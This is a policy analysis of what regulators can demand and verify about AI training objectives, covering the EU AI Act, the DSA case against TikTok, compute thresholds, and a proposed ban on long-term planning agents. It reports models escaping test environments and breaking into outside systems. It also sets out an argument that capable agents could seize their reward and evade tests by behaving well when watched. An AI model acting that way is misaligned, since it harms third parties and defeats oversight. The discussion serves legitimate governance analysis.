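A developer that suspects an agent of altering its measurements can check its own logs, but a regulator has to obtain them first. The law determines how much the regulator can demand and what it then has to prove. A limit on computation, a ban on training a model for some purpose and a duty to protect users each require different evidence.

### What the EU AI Act lets regulators demand

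The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include what the model is "designed to optimise for". That phrase doesn't require providers to prove that the training run matched the objective they state.

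The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice under the Act, recommends about 400 words on the design of the whole training process. Its sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences to make it more useful and align it with human values. The coding company in the running example could write a similar answer, saying that it uses reinforcement learning on programming tasks and rewards correct, readable code. That answer would be accurate but would leave out the weights, the faulty tests and the graders' inputs.

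Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may then request any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies, and it can fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because the AI Office can't judge compliance without reliable information about how companies trained their models. A request for the reward formula would probably be lawful if the formula bears on a risk that the provider has to assess, though the provider could dispute that connection.

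The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to examine the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating EU-wide risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to the model) or other technical means, "including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out detailed rules in July 2026. Access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Evaluators may be able to inspect and change the system's internal state while they use it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' work, so that the company doesn't learn what they tested.

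The provisions on access do not mention reward code or graders. The phrase about employees' access seems to cover them, since the employees who build graders can read them. But the provisions concern access to a model, and a provider could argue that the software that scored its training episodes is not part of the finished model. A regulator that obtained the code could see what the style grader was meant to receive, but could not recover the grader's actual inputs unless someone had logged them during the run.

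### The first requests for information

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents model providers. One set of questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content.

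DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that all the companies had replied by November. On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted her staff had learned of some incidents from the press.

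None of the questions made public so far is about what the companies rewarded their models for. The closest is the Commission's request for information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A full answer would have to cover training, because giving graders access to a model's reasoning during training can make that reasoning less useful to monitors.

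Lawyers also disagree about when the Act begins to apply. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. Either way, companies train models before selling them, so the AI Office will usually have to reconstruct a training signal after the run has ended, when it can no longer sample grader inputs as they are produced.

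Regulators have been slow to gain hands-on access to AI models. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described European regulators as dependent on what companies volunteered. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not produced an agreement. The Commission has since started to build secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These will help it study finished models, but it can only infer the reward from them. Uuk summarises an open letter that criticises the Act because its most demanding duties still rest on what providers declare about themselves.

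### Levels of audit access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues sorted the access that auditors get into four levels in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The right-hand column applies their levels to the coding agent:

| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor could learn about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Requests and answers | Whether it fakes repairs when it can read the tests |
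| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | How close it came to faking a repair when it didn't |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Whether its activations contain signs of a hidden behaviour |
| Outside-the-box | Training code, data, documents and internal test results | What the graders rewarded, and what text they received |

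An auditor with white-box access to every parameter of the coding agent, but without information about its training, could still have to guess whether its terse style came from the style grader or from the base model. Information about training also makes it easier to find hidden behaviour. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams that found the planted objective had both the weights and the training data, and the team that failed had neither.

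American state laws give outside auditors little power to inspect training objectives, and neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives them a right to read reward code. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model. It also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about those risks. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

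A voluntary arrangement could go further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could log a grader's inputs during a training run, change the reasoning in a few trajectories and check whether the reward changed. How much they could verify would depend on which systems the company let them access, and a pledge gives them no legal remedy if the company refuses access to an important training environment.

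### Powers over ranking algorithms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems when the European Commission asks. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms, and Article 69 lets its inspectors visit the premises and demand explanations there. The Commission could use these powers to obtain, for example, the ranking weights that X left out of the code it released in January 2026.

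Ranking formulas are also easier to inspect than training rewards because they are still in use. An inspector can give the system a post, change one feature and see how the score changes. The company that trained a language model applied the reward months earlier, perhaps with a grader it has since retired.

### Rules about means and rules about ends

Access is only useful if the regulator knows what to look for, and that depends on the form of the rule. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes rules that prescribe means, which tell a company what to do, from rules that prescribe ends, which tell it what to achieve. Either sort can apply to one link in the causal chain that leads to harm, or to the harm at the end of it. For a video feed that might damage teenagers' mental health, the four combinations could look like this:

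| | One link in the chain | The final harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Means** | Don't use watch time to choose videos. *Evidence: the ranking code and its inputs* | Assess the risk to users' wellbeing and take reasonable steps to reduce it. *Evidence: the assessment, and whether the steps work* |
| **Ends** | A user who asks for fewer videos on a topic must get at least 80% fewer. *Evidence: tests with trial accounts* | Users' mental health must not get worse because of the feed. *Evidence: an experiment that follows users for months* |

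The rules on the left are easier to verify, but they protect users only if the chosen link matters, and the feed might do just as much harm without watch time. The rules on the right cover the actual concern, but proving a breach takes longer or requires more judgement.

Rule-writers face much the same difficulty as developers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy for its purpose. A rule can be overinclusive, banning more than its purpose requires, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was underinclusive. It banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle. Legally, the missiles were never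 in orbit, so even perfect inspection would not have revealed a violation.

A technical definition can also become outdated quickly. A 1992 American law imposed royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer drives. When MP3 players arrived a few years later, a court found that the law didn't apply to a device that copied music from a computer.

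The paper accepts that lawmakers may use some proxies. "Speed Limit 55" is a poor definition of safe driving, but it is easier for drivers to follow and police to measure than an order to drive safely. The paper recommends using as few proxies as possible, reviewing rules often and stating their purpose in the text. Stating the purpose would especially help a regulator of AI training, since a court could then ask whether a novel grader defeats that purpose even if the rule's definition doesn't mention the grader.

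### Compute thresholds

Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then notify the Commission and take on extra duties. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶.

Someone could prove a failure to notify without seeing the reward, the data or the model. Suppose a company used 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and kept them busy 40% of the time. The total is

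10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

which is just over the EU threshold. Cloud bills, power readings and chip purchases would all help to check the figures.

The compute threshold is a proxy for a model's capability, but a less reliable one than it used to be. According to an essay by the research organisation Epoch AI and contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, pretraining once accounted for 90–99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to ability. Reasoning training then changed the relationship between compute and ability. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on difficult science questions on which GPT-4o had scored 48%, and the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, though that fraction is a guess because OpenAI hasn't published the amounts.

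A company could therefore gain a great deal while staying below the threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Adding a tenth for reasoning training brings the total to 9.9 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

Other computation may not count at all. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to imitate a large one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. Rules typically count only the student's training, according to Epoch AI, and they also leave out the computation used to train and run reward models. A regulator who wants to know what shaped a model would be especially interested in the reward models.

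Regulators still have good reason to count compute. Developers allocate it roughly in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. Epoch AI suggests using it to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and doesn't expect it to predict exactly what they can do. Regulators checking training objectives can also use it only to choose which models to examine, because training a model to be honest can take the same number of operations as training it to keep users talking.

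### TikTok's feed

The Commission's cases against TikTok show how a broad duty works in practice. In February 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that the app's infinite scroll and other features could put people into "autopilot mode", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It issued a second finding, on the protection of minors, in July and a third, on "rabbit holes", in November. In a rabbit hole, the feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image to someone who has watched a few.

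Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the third finding rests on two duties in the DSA. Article 34 requires platforms to assess the risks that their design creates, and Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok's assessment was inadequate or that its safeguards don't work. It doesn't have to prove that TikTok wanted to make anyone anxious or trained its algorithm to do so.

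The Commission's account does describe the ranking signal. According to advertising.gr's Greek-language report on the November findings, *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του*, TikTok's algorithm treats watching and liking as signs of interest. It also gives watch time priority over a user's request to see less of something, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed enough.

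Trial accounts could test that claim. Suppose an inspector uses 200 accounts to watch weight-loss videos for an hour, then presses "not interested" on every such video in half of them. If the next 200 recommendations include an average of 40 weight-loss videos for accounts where the button wasn't pressed and 36 for accounts where it was, the button barely works. Researchers can collect such evidence without the platform's help. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes how Amnesty International documented that the feed drew children who engaged with mental-health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

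The Commission proposes, among other changes, that TikTok stop using watch time as an indicator for recommendations. This would turn a broad duty into a specific rule about methods, and checking compliance would require two inspections. A recommender can use watch time as an input, when it bases recommendations on how long a user watched earlier videos, and also as a target, when training rewards it for choosing videos that people watch for longer. An inspector could check the input by altering the watch times in an account's history and seeing whether the recommendations change. But a system could pass that test even if its training still rewarded long viewing. To check the target, the inspector would have to read the training objective or the formula that combines the system's predictions.

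TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and told Reuters that the November ones were fundamentally inaccurate, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. A final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6% of global turnover, or around $11 billion if its parent ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for at most in 2025. Dittmer argues that enforcement against one company after another is too weak a remedy and calls for binding rules on design. Such rules would make breaches easier to prove but would also give companies a fixed definition to design around.

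### Rules about what a developer is aiming for

Some proposals regulate the objective itself. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional relationships with users. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. China's rules on such services took effect in July 2026.

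The draft's wording shows how hard it is to enforce a ban on a design goal. Suppose a companion app's documents give its goal as "user wellbeing", but its training reward includes the length of each conversation. Dependence appears in neither the stated goal nor the reward code, but it would be an unsurprising result of this training. An inspector who found many dependent users would have evidence of harm, but not evidence that dependence was a design goal. The metrics the company used to choose between versions of the model would be better evidence. If the company saw signs of dependence in a trial and released the version that produced more of them because usage went up, it would struggle to claim that the dependence was an accident.

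The same draft included a much simpler requirement, a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The reminder may do little for a lonely user, but an inspector can check for it by using the app for two hours, without having to establish what the company intended.

Tennessee's SB 1493, introduced in the state Senate at about the same time, would in its original form make it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, or act as a companion, among other things. A prosecutor would have to prove both what the training did and what the developer knew.

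Reward code could settle the first point if it contained instructions for a grader to score warmth and attachment, but most cases would be less obvious. Ordinary preference training tends to produce a chatbot that comforts people who are upset, because judges prefer kind answers, even though no line of code mentions emotional support. Questioning the finished model would confirm that it gives such support but wouldn't show that anyone trained it to. The prosecutor would need messages, meeting notes or test results from before the release. If the developer saw the behaviour in testing and continued with the same training, that might be enough to show knowledge.

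A rule that depends on what a company knows also gives developers a reason not to test for attachment, since a prosecutor could use the results as evidence. A duty to test for specified harms, like the DSA's duty to assess risk, would avoid this problem because failing to test would itself be a breach. The bill is also too broad because, read literally, it could cover nearly every general-purpose chatbot, including ones that calm a frightened user and tell them to call a doctor.

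### A ban on capable long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose a rule that applies earlier in the causal chain than any of these. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them, including powerful pretrained models.

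The argument begins with an agent trained to maximise a reward that people can withhold. If the agent is capable enough, it may get more reward by taking control of whatever delivers the reward and keeping people from interfering. Taking control becomes more attractive the further ahead the agent plans. For example, an obedient agent might earn 1 point a day, while taking control would earn it nothing for 30 days and 2 points a day afterwards. An agent that counts only the next 10 days expects 10 points from obeying and none from taking control. One that counts the next year expects 365 points from obeying and 670 from taking control. The two plans earn the same total over 60 days.

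Cohen and colleagues don't trust testing to reveal which agents would do this. If a test gives a very capable agent a real opportunity to escape human control, the test is itself dangerous. If it doesn't, the agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it has a better opportunity. Regulators have met a simple version of the second problem, involving software that had no plans of its own. Volkswagen misled them for years by selling diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests lasted.

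The incidents of summer 2026 support the first half of this dilemma more than the second. When OpenAI tested models' ability to exploit software flaws in July, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions, according to Hardwareluxx. The test harmed a real company, but it also revealed the behaviour, so testing can still expose dangerous tendencies in models of that capability. Cohen and colleagues' claim is about more capable agents, and the July test is only weak evidence for or against it.

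An inspector could check compliance with parts of the ban before anyone uses the agent. Episode length, discounting and the timing of rewards show how far ahead rewards count in training, and cryptographic proofs might one day let a developer demonstrate these settings without revealing its code. However, relying on these settings would be the rule's weak point, because short episodes don't guarantee short-term aims, as Carlsmith points out. An agent could satisfy a limit on the training horizon and still be the kind that worries Cohen and colleagues.

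"Sufficiently capable" is also hard to define. Because the proposal is based on distrust of tests, regulators would have to judge an agent's capability largely from the resources used to build it, such as compute, and these measures are becoming less reliable. A low threshold would cover useful systems for logistics or scientific research, while a high one might miss a model distilled from a much larger one.

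Another objection is that the argument is strongest for an agent that pursues reward, and trained models may learn to pursue something else. Cohen and colleagues could reply that this uncertainty doesn't make the agent safe, particularly if testing can't resolve it. That seems correct, but it supports caution about many kinds of capable agents, not specifically those that plan over long horizons.

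The hardest objection to answer may be that companies want agents that can complete longer tasks without help, and a country that banned them on its own would give up the benefits while others kept building them. An effective ban would therefore need an international agreement and some way to detect undeclared training runs, which no government can yet do reliably. A ban is most convincing for a narrow class of systems whose failure could be irreversible, because regulators could not wait for evidence of harm and then correct the rule.

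### Judging outcomes and requiring disclosure

For most other systems, regulators can wait for some evidence, and a rule about outcomes has clear advantages. It applies to the harm itself, doesn't become outdated when companies change their training methods, and doesn't require the regulator to understand a reward model with billions of parameters. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires an independent audit that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. An auditor can calculate that from the results, whatever objective the developer used.

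Rules based on outcome measures are least useful when harm is slow, rare or hard to trace to its cause. Outcomes are easier to measure for a hiring tool, which makes thousands of similar decisions with recorded results. If a person becomes depressed after a year with a companion app, many other things will also have changed, and only a large randomised study could separate the app's effect from theirs. A company can also treat an outcome measure as a target, so a hiring tool might equalise the selection ratio by inviting more women to interviews that never lead to jobs.

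Disclosure rules are cheaper and apply sooner. When Twitter published its ranking weights, outsiders could see how much each reaction counted without anyone having to prove a violation. Even a vague disclosure can help, because it commits the company to a statement that others can contradict. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. If a provider tells the AI Office that it optimises its assistant for accuracy and usefulness, and an employee later sends in a reward formula that gives a third of the weight to conversation length, the Commission could still fine the provider for a misleading answer, even if no rule forbids that reward.
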